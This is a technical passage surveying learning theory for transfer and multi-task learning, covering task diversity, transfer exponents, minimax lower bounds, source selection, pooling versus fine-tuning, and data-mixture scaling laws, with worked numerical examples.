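For general classes of heads, Xu and Tewari use a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of cases can be if the earlier cases never settle the next one. While the number of source tasks, T, is below this dimension, some target's gap can be at least T/2 times the average source gap.

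Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a more favourable nonlinear case, in which the representation is a single number and the heads are increasing functions of it. For targets whose head lies within ε of some weighted average of the source heads, they prove diversity with a floor of ε and a constant of at most T. The factor T covers the worst case, where the weighted average puts all its weight on one source task and that task accounts for the whole source gap.

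Xu and Tewari's simulations agree with their theorems. They pretrained networks on one regression task with several outputs, which is equivalent to several source tasks, and held the total number of output values at 4,000. Target error fell as they spread these values over more outputs. Pretraining with nonlinear source heads gave no significant benefit over training on the target data alone, and heads with two or three layers seemed to hurt performance. The equivalence between outputs and tasks also helps explain why pretraining on one large classification dataset can work, since each class has its own linear head.

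### Different inputs and dependent data

Zhang and colleagues keep linear heads but allow any representation, and they drop the assumption that all tasks have the same inputs. Let M_j be the matrix M computed with the inputs of source task j, and M₀ the same matrix for the target. Their input coverage μ_X is the smallest number for which M₀ is at most μ_X·M_j in every direction, for every source task and every representation. Then

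a₀ᵀM₀a₀ ≤ μ_F · (average of a_jᵀM₀a_j) ≤ μ_F·μ_X · (average of a_jᵀM_ja_j).

The first inequality accounts for the change of head and the second for the change of inputs, so 1/ν = μ_X·μ_F. When all tasks have the same inputs, μ_X is 1. For linear representations, μ_X is at most the largest ratio, over all directions, of the target inputs' mean square to a source task's. If that ratio is 3 and μ_F is 10, 1/ν is at most 30. A flexible representation can be right on every source input and wrong everywhere else, so even identical heads do not help if the target inputs lie elsewhere.

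For squared loss and a single output, their bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

E_Q ≲ σ²·r/n + μ_X·μ_F·σ²·(r/N + C_Φ/(N·T)),

where σ² is the noise variance. With the starting numbers from the table, r = 10 and σ² = 1, this is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, compared with 0.55 from the general bound. The improvement comes from the fast rate of squared loss, which a bound for general losses cannot use.

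The bound holds once N is at least of the order of r + C_Φ/T, which is 20 in this example. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier analyses needed at least as many examples per task as there are input dimensions, which is 10,000 for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels.

The new bound also allows the examples within a task to depend on one another, as successive states of a robot do. A standard technique cuts the sequence into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and counts only the blocks, so 10,000 steps in blocks of 50 count as 200 examples. In the new bound, dependence raises only the minimum sample size. Above that minimum, 10,000 dependent steps give an error of the same order as 10,000 independent examples. The noise in each label must still be unpredictable from the past, so that every step provides a new measurement even if the state has hardly changed.

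Zhang and colleagues estimate ν for a single representation by dividing its average source error by its target error, both with fitted heads. They prove that this ratio converges to the right value when the labels have no noise. Noise adds the same variance to both errors, which moves the ratio toward 1. For example, if the source gap is 0.001, the target gap is 0.01 and the noise variance is 1, the ratio converges to about 0.99, although the true value is 0.1. The estimate also requires target labels, and it applies to only one representation, while the theorem requires a ν that holds for all of them.

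### Imitation, meta-learning and in-context learning

In imitation learning, a model learns to control a system from an expert's demonstrations. The expert's controller influences which states the system visits, so tasks with different heads usually have different inputs. The inputs are also dependent over time.

Zhang and colleagues simulated carts that must keep a pole upright, with different masses and pole lengths. All the experts located the same two key points in a camera image, and each applied its own linear filter and controller, so the tasks shared a representation by design. The researchers pretrained networks on several systems, with ten demonstrations of each, and then fitted only a new last layer for the target system. With few target demonstrations, these networks did better than networks trained on the target alone. The advantage levelled off once target demonstrations outnumbered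 the ten per source task. This fits the term r/N, which does not shrink as target data grow.

Meta-learning often treats the source tasks as random draws from a population of tasks. Under that assumption, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016) give a bound of order 1/√T + 1/√n, which does not improve with more examples per source task. According to Tripuraneni and colleagues, the dependence on T cannot be improved in that framework. If only 1% of tasks use a certain feature, a random sample of 100 tasks misses it 37% of the time, and more data on those tasks cannot reveal it. The task diversity assumption avoids this problem by requiring the source tasks to cover the features. Random heads from a well-spread normal distribution satisfy it with high probability once there are enough of them.

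In-context learning, where a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, can fail for the same reason. Suppose every pretraining prompt contains noisy examples of a linear function of two independent inputs, and the weight on the second input is always zero. The best predictor for these prompts does not use the second input. If the outputs in a new prompt depend only on the second input, its predictions approach zero as the number of examples grows. A linear head fitted to the two raw inputs would learn this task from a few examples.

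### Several sources with their own exponents

Task diversity weights all source tasks equally, so adding more tasks can worsen its bound. Suppose 99 source tasks use only the first feature and one uses only the second, so λ is 0.01. Adding 900 more tasks that use only the first feature lowers λ to 0.001 and raises the source part of the bound at least threefold, although no information is lost. Giving half the weight to the one unusual task would reduce the constant to 2, but this requires knowing which task it is.

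Hanneke and Kpotufe study how to choose among sources in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, for finished models instead of representations. Each source t has its own transfer exponent ρ_t, all the sources share a best model with the target, and all have the same noise exponent β. Put the sources in order from the smallest exponent to the largest, with the target's own data included at exponent 1. Let S_k be the number of examples in the first k datasets and ρ̄_k the average exponent of those examples. When every exponent is at least 1, the minimax rate is, up to constants and logarithms,

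the smallest value over k of S_k^(−1/((2−β)·ρ̄_k)).

This is an oracle rate, because the method that achieves it requires the exponents as input. It pools the k best datasets and ignores the rest. The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of sources, but only the T + 1 cut-offs in this order matter.

Suppose β = 0 and the sources supply 1,000 examples with exponent 1 and 100,000 with exponent 4. The formula gives an error of about 0.23 for all the data together, but the examples with exponent 1 alone give about 0.03, so the best choice is to discard the other 99% of the data.

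### When pooling is enough

Whether pooling all the sources does harm depends on the noise. With S examples in total, empirical risk minimisation on the pool has an average excess risk of about S^(−1/(2−β)), so the excess risks summed over all examples come to about S^((1−β)/(2−β)). In the worst case, this whole sum comes from the good sources.

When β = 1, the sum stays constant however much data the pool contains. The average excess risk on S_k good examples is then at most of order 1/S_k, the same bound as if the method had used only those examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe conclude that pooling is nearly optimal in this case, whichever task is the target.

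At β = 0 the sum grows as √S. With 1,000 good examples among 101,000, the resulting bound on excess risk for the good sources is 0.32, so using all the exponents together gives a better guarantee for the pool, 0.23. Pooling is still enough if a fixed share of the examples comes from good sources. With 1,000 good examples out of 2,000, the bound is 0.045, close to the 0.03 from the good examples alone.

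An example based on a construction by Hanneke and Kpotufe shows that the harm is real, not an artifact of a loose bound. The model must choose a label for one particular input. Every source example contains this input, with the right label 50.01% of the time. Half of the target examples contain it, with the right label 75% of the time, so choosing the wrong label adds 0.25 to target excess risk. Among a million source examples, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Adding 300 target examples raises the average lead by only 75. The majority label in the pooled data is therefore wrong about 39% of the time, while the majority label in the 300 target examples alone would almost never be wrong. The same mistake adds only 0.0002 to source excess risk.

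### No method can always find the good sources

With a single source, some method always matches the oracle rate without being given the exponent, but this can be impossible with many sources. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove this impossibility for any β below 1 when each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples. Without information about which sources are closest to the target, no method can then guarantee a better rate than n^(−1/(2−β)), which the n target examples alone give. A method given a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target can bring the error as low as desired if there are enough sources.

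Suppose a million sources are right 50.01% of the time and another 100 are always right, with one example from each and no target labels. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 300 on average, again with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the majority is wrong about 38% of the time. The reliable sources can't be identified from the data, because each source has given only one label. Someone who knew the ranking could get the answer from the 100 reliable labels.

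More examples per source make the reliable sources easier to identify. With five labels from each source, about 62,500 noisy sources have unanimous labels by chance, enough to hide the 100 reliable ones. With 20 labels, only about two do, so the reliable sources stand out. At β = 0, adding more noisy sources would hide them again. For larger β, the noisy sources in the proof must also show the informative input only rarely, which makes unanimous datasets less likely to arise by chance. The theorem therefore requires fewer than 2/β − 1 examples per source, which allows at most 18 at β = 0.1 and two at β = 1/2. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether larger datasets would let a method rank the sources from the data alone.

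A ranking of the datasets is enough to reach the oracle rate, even without knowing the exponents or β. For each k, the procedure pools the k best-ranked datasets and keeps every model whose error is too close to the lowest to rule out. It then returns any model kept at every k. The shared best model is very probably among these, and any other must be nearly as good on each pool, including the one at the best cut-off. The ranking can contain mistakes, as long as they don't move a source across that cut-off.

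When a distribution drifts and the most recent examples are the most relevant, the order of the examples in time can provide such a ranking. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the excess risk can then fall to zero as the history grows, even if each distribution stays a fixed total variation distance from the one before. They say earlier work on drift did not guarantee this. Their result requires that the best model never changes and that enough of the past distributions have small exponents.

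## Can any learning method beat the fractional rate?

Most of the rates so far are upper bounds for empirical risk minimisation, so they do not rule out a method that does better with the same data. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that with one source and a fixed model class, no method can guarantee a better rate on the basis of the exponents alone.

Their theorem, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, concerns methods with N labelled source examples and n labelled target examples. Let

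r = min{ (d/N)^(1/((2−β_P)ρ)), (d/n)^(1/(2−β_Q)) },

where d is the VC dimension of H. The theorem requires d to be at least 9, ρ to be at least 1, both noise exponents to be below 1 and r to be at most 1/2. For every method, there is then a pair of distributions with these exponents, and with all constants at most 1, on which the target excess risk exceeds c·r with probability at least 2%. The number c is the same for all problems, and the method may even return a model outside H. A 2% chance may sound negligible, but it keeps the average excess risk above 0.02·c·r, which is of the same order as r.

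The term in N is the rate obtained by converting source risk into target risk, and the term in n is the usual rate for training on target data alone. Up to constants and logarithms, no method can guarantee a better rate than training on the better dataset alone.

For d = 10, a million source examples, ρ = 2 and β_P = β_Q = 0, the source term is (10/1,000,000)^(1/4), or about 0.056. With 1,000 target labels, the target term is 0.1, so r is 0.056. With 10,000 target labels, the target term is 0.032, and the million source examples no longer improve the rate.

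### Tasks that the data cannot tell apart

The proof builds a family of source-target pairs that have the same inputs and differ only in their labels. It takes d − 1 inputs that H can label in every possible way and gives each one a hidden right label. In both domains, each input's label is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. There are 2^(d−1) ways to choose the right labels, and each gives a different pair.

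The probabilities are set so that a model that is wrong on all these inputs has target excess risk E_Q = ε and source excess risk E_P = ε^ρ. A model that is wrong on a share s of them has E_Q = sε and E_P = sε^ρ. Since s is at most 1 and ρ is at least 1, sε^ρ is at least (sε)^ρ, so every pair has transfer exponent ρ with constant 1.

If right labels are more likely than wrong ones by b, it takes about 1/b² labels to detect the difference. To give the source the noise exponent β_P, the proof sets the total source probability of these inputs to ε^(ρβ_P) and b to ε^(ρ(1−β_P)). Each input then has about N·ε^(ρβ_P)/d source labels, and these reveal the right one only if

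N·ε^(ρ(2−β_P))/d

is at least about 1. The same calculation for the target gives n·ε^(2−β_Q)/d. When ε is a small multiple of r, both quantities are small. Any method then has to guess many of the labels, and its target excess risk is of order ε. The formal proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any procedure can identify one distribution among many similar ones.

In the example with d = 10, there are nine such inputs. Suppose they are equally common, and labels are right 50.07% of the time on the source and 51.87% on the target. Among a million source examples, each input appears about 111,000 times. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 156 on average, with a standard deviation of 333, so the majority label is wrong about 32% of the time. If the right labels are chosen at random, no method that uses only source data can do better than picking the majority label. The average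 target excess risk is then 0.32 × 0.037, or about 0.012, which is roughly a fifth of the 0.056 that the formula gives without constants.

Unlabelled data cannot help, because all the pairs have the same input distributions. The theorem leaves out noiseless labels, but a simpler argument covers them. If each special input has a source probability of 1/N, about 37% of them never appear in the source sample, and a method has to guess their labels.

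### A method that does not need the exponent

Which dataset to ignore depends on ρ, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give an algorithm that achieves the better of the two rates without needing the value of ρ. It uses the target sample to rule out bad models, then returns the remaining model with the fewest mistakes on the source sample.

A model h survives if its error rate on the target sample exceeds the lowest in H by at most

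c·√(D·A) + c·A.

Here D is the share of target examples on which h disagrees with the model that has the lowest error, and A is d/n up to logarithmic factors. This margin allows for differences that chance alone could produce. It contains neither ρ nor the noise exponents, since D is computed from the sample.

With high probability, the best model shared by source and target survives. The survivor with the fewest source mistakes then has a source excess risk of order (d/N)^(1/(2−β_P)). The proof uses the transfer exponent, which the algorithm does not need, to convert this into the source term of r. Every survivor also has a target excess risk of order at most (d/n)^(1/(2−β_Q)), because models with higher risk would have been eliminated using the target sample. Both bounds hold for the model that the algorithm returns, so the smaller one applies.

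If the source and target have different best models, the argument for the source term fails, but the bound from the target sample still holds. A misleading source can therefore make the guarantee at most a constant factor worse than the one for target data alone.

Ordinary validation, which trains one model on each dataset and keeps whichever does better on held-out target data, doesn't achieve the better of the two rates. Suppose the only input has a positive label 52% of the time in both domains, and there is enough source data to establish this. With 100 target labels for training and 100 more for validation, negative labels outnumber positive ones in both sets about 10% of the time. Validation then picks the wrong model, which adds 0.04 to the error rate. A better rule keeps the source-trained model unless the target-trained model beats it by more than chance could explain. Hanneke and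 Kpotufe prove that this rule achieves the better rate, with the floor added to the source term when the best models differ.

They also analyse the reverse of their algorithm, which minimises target error among the models that the source data cannot rule out. This resembles fine-tuning, and a developer can discard the source data once those models are known. The reversed algorithm needs the source and target to share a best model, because otherwise the source data may rule out every model that is good on the target. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) adapts the original algorithm to outlier detection and again achieves the better of two rates without knowing the exponent.

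A reviewer of Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2019 NeurIPS paper asked whether these procedures are computable or NP-hard. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is already hard for many classes, and the constraint adds to the difficulty. For linear regression, however, Hanneke and Kpotufe note in their 2026 paper that the sets of surviving models are convex, so the search is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently.

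### What source data are worth

Setting the two terms of r equal gives the number of target labels that N source examples can replace. Call it ñ:

(d/ñ)^(1/(2−β_Q)) = (d/N)^(1/((2−β_P)ρ)),

so

ñ = d·(N/d)^((2−β_Q)/((2−β_P)ρ)).

In the example this is 10 × √100,000, so the million source examples are worth about 3,200 target examples. The Hanneke and Kpotufe formula given earlier omits d and would give 1,000. The difference grows with the model class, as the table shows for a million source examples with ρ = 2 and equal noise exponents.

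| VC dimension d | Worth in target examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 |

The exponent applies to the number of examples per dimension. A large class has fewer examples per dimension, so the fractional exponent raises its error by a smaller factor, although its overall error is still higher.

Up to constants, r equals (d/(ñ + n))^(1/(2−β_Q)), because ñ + n is at most twice the larger of ñ and n. Adding 3,162 target labels to the million source examples therefore cuts the error in this formula from 0.056 to 0.040, a constant-factor gain that does not change the minimax rate.

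A developer can use the same comparison to decide whether to buy source or target labels. Reaching a target excess risk of ε takes about d/ε^(2−β_Q) target labels or d/ε^((2−β_P)γ/β_P) source labels, where γ is the marginal transfer exponent. With clean labels, d = 10 and γ = 2, an excess risk of 0.05 takes 200 target labels or 4,000 source labels, so source labels are the better buy if each costs less than a twentieth as much as a target label. An excess risk of 0.01 takes 1,000 target labels or 100,000 source labels, so each source label has to cost less than a hundredth as much.

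Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheaper option, source labels alone or target labels alone, without knowing any of the exponents. It spends equal amounts on source and target labels, doubles the spending each round and stops when either dataset is enough. To check the source data, it tests whether the models that those data cannot rule out nearly agree on a large pool of unlabelled target inputs. The guarantee requires source and target to share a best model.

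### Beyond power laws

The lower bound does not depend on the link being a power law. In their 2026 paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the power with a non-decreasing function f and consider all pairs whose weak modulus satisfies δ(ε) ≤ f(ε) for ε up to 1/4. No method can then guarantee better than order

min{ (d/n)^(1/(2−β_Q)), f(c₀·(d/N)^(1/(2−β_P))) },

where c₀ is a constant. For this to hold in every model class, f must not fall much faster than in proportion to ε. Precisely, there must be a constant κ with α·f(ε) ≤ κ·f(αε) for all α and ε between 0 and 1. Every concave f qualifies with κ = 1, including power laws with ρ ≥ 1, with or without a floor.

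This condition comes from the construction with hidden labels. A model that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has a tenth of both the source and the target excess risk of a model that is wrong on all of them. If f(ε) = ε², which is super-transfer with ρ = 1/2, a tenth of the source excess risk allows only a hundredth of the target excess risk, so the construction breaks the assumption. For such functions, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove the bound with d replaced by 1, and with d itself only for some model classes. They leave open whether faster rates are possible for the other classes.

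The theorem also covers links that no finite exponent describes. One such link is f(ε) = 1/(1 + ln(1/ε)), the curve from the earlier example with extremely thin source data. For this link, no method that uses only source data can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/ln(N/d).

*Limits of Model Selection Under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) had already proved a lower bound for power laws with a floor. The bound adds the floor to the source term of r. A construction from the 2026 paper shows why the floor is unavoidable. Two rare inputs each have a target probability equal to the floor. Both are negative on the source, but exactly one is positive on the target, and the target sample is too small to contain either. Labelling both negative adds error equal to the floor. Guessing which one is positive adds either no error or twice the floor, so the average is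 the same.

In linear regression with d inputs and noise variance σ², the 2026 lower bound is of order

min{ dσ²/n, Λdσ²/N + floor },

where Λ is again the largest ratio of target to source mean squares. There is no fractional power here, even though the approach to the floor had ρ = 2, because the cross term can at most double the total.

The 2026 paper also gives a simple method that adapts to the true weak modulus, whatever its shape. The method finds the set of models that the source data cannot rule out and the set that the target data cannot rule out, then returns any model in both. If the sets don't overlap, it returns the model with the lowest error on the target sample. In that case the target data have ruled out all the nearly optimal source models, so the returned model does better on the target than they do. Its target excess risk is therefore at most δ(ε_P), where ε_P is the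 source rate. In some problems, choosing a model from the overlap gives better results than using either dataset alone, and the strong modulus describes this improvement.

### The worst case over a class

A minimax rate is the best guarantee for the hardest pair in a class, and the hardest pair changes with the sample size. In the example with nine inputs, suppose the pair stays fixed and the source sample grows from a million to 100 million. Right labels then outnumber wrong ones by about 15,600 at each input, with a standard deviation of 3,333, so the majority is almost never wrong. The average target excess risk falls from 0.012 to less than a ten-millionth, while r falls only from 0.056 to 0.018. The lower bound still holds at the larger sample size, but for a different pair whose labels are even closer to coin tosses.

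Some fixed pairs follow the slow rate. In the threshold example where source density falls to zero at the cut-off, the largest cut-off consistent with the data shrinks as N^(-1/2). But the class of pairs with ρ = 2 also contains every pair with ρ = 1 and a suitable constant. The adaptive algorithm gets the faster rate on those pairs because it doesn't use ρ.

Other assumptions lead to other minimax rates. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study problems where the source's decision boundary may be tilted away from the target's. They write s for the strength of the source signal in the target's direction and τ for the largest possible tilt. In a fixed dimension, the minimax rate is

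1 / (n + N·s²/(1 + N·τ²)).

With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, 100 source examples are worth 20 target examples and 10,000 are worth 96, leaving out constants. No source sample is worth more than s²/τ², or 100, target examples, because source data can reveal the source boundary exactly but not which way it is tilted from the target boundary. In the terms used here, this is a linear link with a floor of order τ²/s². Chen and Feng also give a method that adapts to unknown s and τ, up to a logarithmic factor, by checking a source-assisted model against separate target data.

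A source can also have value that none of these measures capture. If its labels are systematically reversed, the floor is high, but someone who knows about the reversal can flip them. Chen and Feng prove that reweighting the original examples cannot replace flipping the labels. When the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and non-negative weights have an exponentially larger worst-case risk than the best unrestricted method.

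For some classes, combining the two datasets gives a faster rate than using either alone, as in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) and one regime of *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026).

### When the model class is also a choice

In practice a developer also has to choose the model class, for example by setting the width of a neural network, and each class has its own exponent and floor. Hanneke and colleagues study a sequence of classes, each containing the one before. They show that even for simple networks with one input, the exponent can rise with width while the floor falls.

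Suppose the labels are clean, with a million source examples and too little target data to matter. A small class has d = 2, ρ = 1 and a floor of 0.01, so its bound is about 0.01. A larger class contains the best source model and has d = 10, ρ = 4 and no floor, so its bound is 0.056. The small class has the better guarantee until there are about a billion source examples.

Someone who knows which class has the best bound can achieve it. Hanneke and colleagues' method doesn't need that knowledge, but it achieves only the bound for the smallest class that contains the best source model overall. That bound is 0.056 here. For each class, the method finds the models that are not ruled out by the source data. It then looks for a model that is among these in every class from some size upward, with that size as small as possible. Finally, it compares this model with one trained on the target data,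 so the guarantee is never much worse than for target data alone.

They also prove that no method can do better without further assumptions about the classes, and that the gap to the best class can be arbitrarily large. This is unusual, because with data from a single distribution, standard model selection does nearly as well as if the right class were known. The result holds even when labels are clean, whereas the impossibility result for many sources requires noisy labels.

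In their construction, the small class has two models that differ only on an interval A, and the larger class adds two that differ only on an interval B. Each pair contains a model that is optimal on the target. With a million source examples and exponents of 1 and 2, each interval has a source probability of about 0.00000003. One interval has the same probability on the target, while the other has a target probability of 0.00018. Someone who knows which interval is rarer on the target can choose either model from the pair that differs there and have almost no excess target error. If the learner also has 150 target labels, the combined sample has at least a seven in eight chance of containing no input from A or B, in which case the data do not show which pair to choose from.

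Unlabelled target inputs would solve this particular problem. Out of 100,000, about 18 would fall in the more common interval and probably none in the other. The theorem applies only to methods that use labelled samples alone, so it does not rule out better model selection with a large pool of unlabelled target data.

The same kind of gap appears with several sources. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) constructs problems where no adaptive method learns faster than pooling all the data, even though a method that knew the exponents could.

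## When do source and target data together do better than either alone?

A transfer exponent limits how badly a model with low source risk can do on the target. It does not specify which models have low source risk, so it cannot show whether the source and target samples leave the same models in doubt. In the lower-bound construction with hidden labels, they do, because each input's label is hard to determine from either sample. Every class of problems defined by an exponent of at least 1 contains such cases. An exponent alone can therefore promise only the better of two separate errors,

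min{ε_Q, δ(ε_P)},

where ε_Q is the target excess risk achievable from target data alone, ε_P is the source excess risk achievable from source data alone, and δ is the weak modulus.

If the two samples rule out different models, using both can give a much lower error than using either alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe capture this with the strong modulus, δ(ε1, ε2). Its definition starts with the models whose target excess risk is at most ε1 and keeps those whose source risk is within ε2 of the lowest in that group. The strong modulus is the largest target excess risk among the models kept.

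The strong modulus is never larger than min{ε1, δ(ε2)}. Hanneke and Kpotufe call a problem weak transfer if the two are always equal, and strong transfer if the strong modulus is sometimes smaller.

### Spurious features

Their main motivation is the case where an irrelevant feature, such as a photograph's background colour, predicts the label in the source as well as the relevant feature does. Suppose each image has a shape score and a background score, both uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is positive when the shape score is above 1/2. The two scores are always equal in the source and independent in the target. H contains the thresholds on either score.

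A rule that cuts off either the shape score or the background score at t has source error |t − 1/2|. On the target, a shape rule has the same error, but a background rule is wrong half the time for every t. The weak modulus is therefore 1/2, however small the source risk.

With a million source examples and 20 target labels, the source data locate the cut-off to within about a millionth but contain no information about which score to use. The target data alone give an error of about 0.05. The target labels almost always rule out the background, because the background rule with cut-off 1/2 agrees with all 20 of them only about once in a million samples. The source data then fix the cut-off on the shape score. The combined error is about a millionth, 50,000 times lower than the better of the two separate errors. This matches the strong modulus, δ(0.05, 0.000001) = 0.000001.

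Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a lower bound for classification in terms of the strong modulus. If a given function has the shape a strong modulus must have, no method can guarantee an error of lower order over all pairs whose strong modulus stays below that function.

### When the two moduli differ

For the two moduli to give the same bound at every pair of risk levels, two conditions must hold. (For finite classes, ε1 must be rounded down to a target risk that some model has.) One condition is that, for any source budget ε2 and any achievable target risk between the floor and the worst case δ(ε2), some model has about that target risk and a source risk no higher than that of a nearly worst model. Source data then cannot rule out this model without also ruling out the nearly worst one.

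The other condition is that, for any ε1 below the floor, among models with target excess risk at most ε1, those with the lowest source risk have the highest target risk. For example, if a model is a threshold on a single score, inputs are uniform, and the best cut-off is 0.6 on the source and 0.5 on the target, the floor is 0.1. Among cut-offs with target error at most 0.04, the best on the source is 0.54, whose target error is the full 0.04. Once the target data have brought the error below 0.1, more source data only move the cut-off toward 0.6 and away from 0.5.

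In the image example, the second condition fails. Only shape rules have a target error of at most 0.04, and among those the best one also does best on the source data.

There is never a gap when the loss and the model class are both convex, where a convex class contains every weighted average of its models. Suppose one model h has low source risk but a target risk above ε1, and another model h′ has low source risk and a target risk of at most ε1. As the weighted average of the two shifts from h′ to h, convexity keeps its source risk low, and its target risk changes continuously. Some average therefore has low source risk and a target risk of exactly ε1, the most that the target data allow.

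A regression example from Hanneke and Kpotufe shows how the convexity of the function class affects the benefit of combining source and target data. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, the source always has x₁ = x₂, and the target inputs are independent with mean square 1. If the class contains only multiples of x₁ and multiples of x₂, it is not convex. A few target labels then rule out x₂, and the source data can be used to estimate the coefficient of x₁. If the class is the convex set of all functions w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the source data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, and target data are needed to find the individual weights. With noise variance 1 and 100 target labels, target data alone give an error of about 0.02. Adding unlimited source data reduces the error to about 0.01 but does not change the rate at which it falls as target labels are added.

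### Where common procedures fall short

Pooling the samples and fine-tuning both work in the image example because source and target share a best model and the labels have no noise. A small change makes both fail. Suppose the background rule is right on 99.9% of source examples and the shape rule on 99.8%. On the target, the shape rule is always right and the background rule is right half the time. With a million source and 1,000 target examples, the shape rule makes about 2,000 mistakes in the pool and the background rule about 1,500, so pooling picks the background rule, which has a target error of 1/2. Using the target data alone would easily have ruled that rule out. Adding source data has made the result worse, which is called negative transfer.

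As before, fine-tuning means choosing among the models that the source data have not ruled out. In a neural network, this corresponds to training the lower layers on the source, freezing them, and retraining the top layers on the target. In the changed example, a million source examples rule out every shape rule, so fine-tuning can only return a background rule.

Choosing by target validation has a different weakness. It compares only two finished models, so it can't combine the right feature from one with the accurate cut-off from the other. In the original example, if ties are broken at random, the source-trained model uses the background score about half the time. When it does, validation selects the target-trained model, which has an error of about 0.05. The more careful rule that allows for chance differences fails in the same way.

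### Confidence sets

Hanneke and Kpotufe's method builds a set of models from each sample. With high probability, the set contains every model with excess risk at most ε/C and none with excess risk above ε, for some constant C. In classification, a simple version of this set contains every model whose sample error is within about √(d/n) of the lowest. More elaborate sets adapt to the noise and recover the faster rates.

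If the two sets overlap, this method can return any model in both, as the simpler method does. If they don't, it returns the model with the lowest source error in a somewhat smaller target set. In the original image example, the overlap contains only shape rules with a cut-off near 1/2. In the changed example there is no overlap, because the source set contains only background rules and the target set only shape rules. The method then uses the source data to choose among the shape rules. The simpler method, which adapts only to the weak modulus, would ignore the source data here.

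The resulting target error is on the order of the strong modulus, and achieving it requires no advance knowledge of how source and target are related. With suitable constants, the error is also never worse than the better of the two separate guarantees. However, when the sets don't overlap, the source rate can be slower than usual, because the noise may be benign over the whole class but not among the models that the target data haven't ruled out.

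### Mixing samples during training

Searching through sets of models can require a lot of computation, and most large models are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model on one example or a small batch at a time. In *Mixed-Sample SGD*, Deng and Kpotufe (2025) analyse a version that chooses at each step between a source and a target example. It is designed to minimise source error while keeping target error within 6ε_Q of the lowest achievable on the target sample.

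A number λ sets the chance of drawing a source example to 1/(1 + λ), so when λ = 0, every example comes from the source, and when λ = 3, three quarters come from the target. A second model trains on target data in parallel. λ tends to rise when the main model's target loss exceeds the second model's by more than 6ε_Q, and to fall otherwise. Finally, the method averages the models from all the steps and, if necessary, moves the average to the nearest model that satisfies the limit on target error.

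For linear regression with d inputs and noise variance σ², the target excess risk matches the order of the lower bound given earlier. The method needs no cross-validation to set how much it relies on the source, and in simulations it did about as well as a penalised method that needs it.

The guarantee on running time is much weaker. The theorem's step count grows as 1/(ε_Q·ε_P)². With d = 10, σ² = 1, 1,000 target examples and 100,000 source examples, ε_Q is about 0.01 and ε_P about 0.0001, so the count is about 10¹², ignoring constants that depend on the problem. The theorem shows that updates that need little computation can reach the statistical rate given enough steps, but it does not explain why the method works in far fewer steps in practice.

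### A convex problem where combining improves the rate

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* that the joint minimax rate for linear regression can be strictly faster than both separate rates. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* shows that pretraining followed by fine-tuning can reach this joint rate. The moduli give no reason to expect this improvement, because squared loss on linear functions is convex.

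The model has infinitely many features, and source and target share the same coefficients. Feature j has mean square j^(-a) on the source and j^(-b) on the target, so if b exceeds a, later features have larger mean squares on the source than on the target. Leaving out every feature after feature m adds at most about m^(-2q) to target risk, where q is a smoothness parameter.

The minimax risk is then, up to constants, the smallest value over m of

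m^(-2q) + Σ_{j≤m} 1/(n + N·j^(b−a)).

Each feature the method estimates adds one term to the sum, whose denominator is the total information about that feature from both samples. One source example gives as much information about feature j as j^(b−a) target examples.

When b − a = 2 and q = 2, 100,000 target examples alone are enough to estimate about 13 features, and the formula gives an error of 0.00016. With 10,000 source examples alone, many more features can be estimated, but the first few are estimated less accurately, and the formula also gives 0.00016. Using both datasets gives 0.000045, nearly four times lower. With 10 billion target and 100 million source examples, using both reduces the error about elevenfold. When N = n^0.8, as in both examples, the error scales as n^(-0.8) with either dataset alone and as n^(-0.9) with both.

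Target data provide most of the information up to about feature (n/N)^(1/(b−a)), which is feature 3 in the smaller example, and source data provide most of it after that. Wu and colleagues prove that the joint rate is faster only if b − a is greater than 1 and N grows strictly faster than n^(1−(b−a)/(1+2q)), which here is n^0.6, and strictly slower than n. With fewer source examples, the source data are more informative only for features that the target data could not estimate. With more, the source data are at least as informative as the target data for every feature. If b − a is at most 1, most of the error comes from the last features estimated, where only one dataset matters.

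*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* first fits the source data with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. It then fits the target data with a second regression that penalises moving away from the source coefficients. With the right penalties, a deterministic approximation to this method's risk falls at the joint minimax rate whenever that rate is faster than the rates for source data alone and target data alone. The paper proves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the average risk itself when fine-tuning uses a single pass of SGD. The right source penalty depends only on the source data, so one pretrained model can serve many targets.

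Experiments with language models give weaker support. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 81.5 million parameters on text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the target, and on six other kinds of text. When the other text grew as n^1.25, the loss on StackExchange fell faster for the mixture than for either dataset alone. At n^0.75 and n^1.75 they saw no noticeable improvement in the rate. There is a favourable range of exponents, as in the theory, but 1.25 lies outside the range the linear theory predicts, and n varied only fivefold. The other paper fine-tuned a small language model on Python code and found that the faster rate became less pronounced after more passes over the target data.

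### Do the two results conflict?

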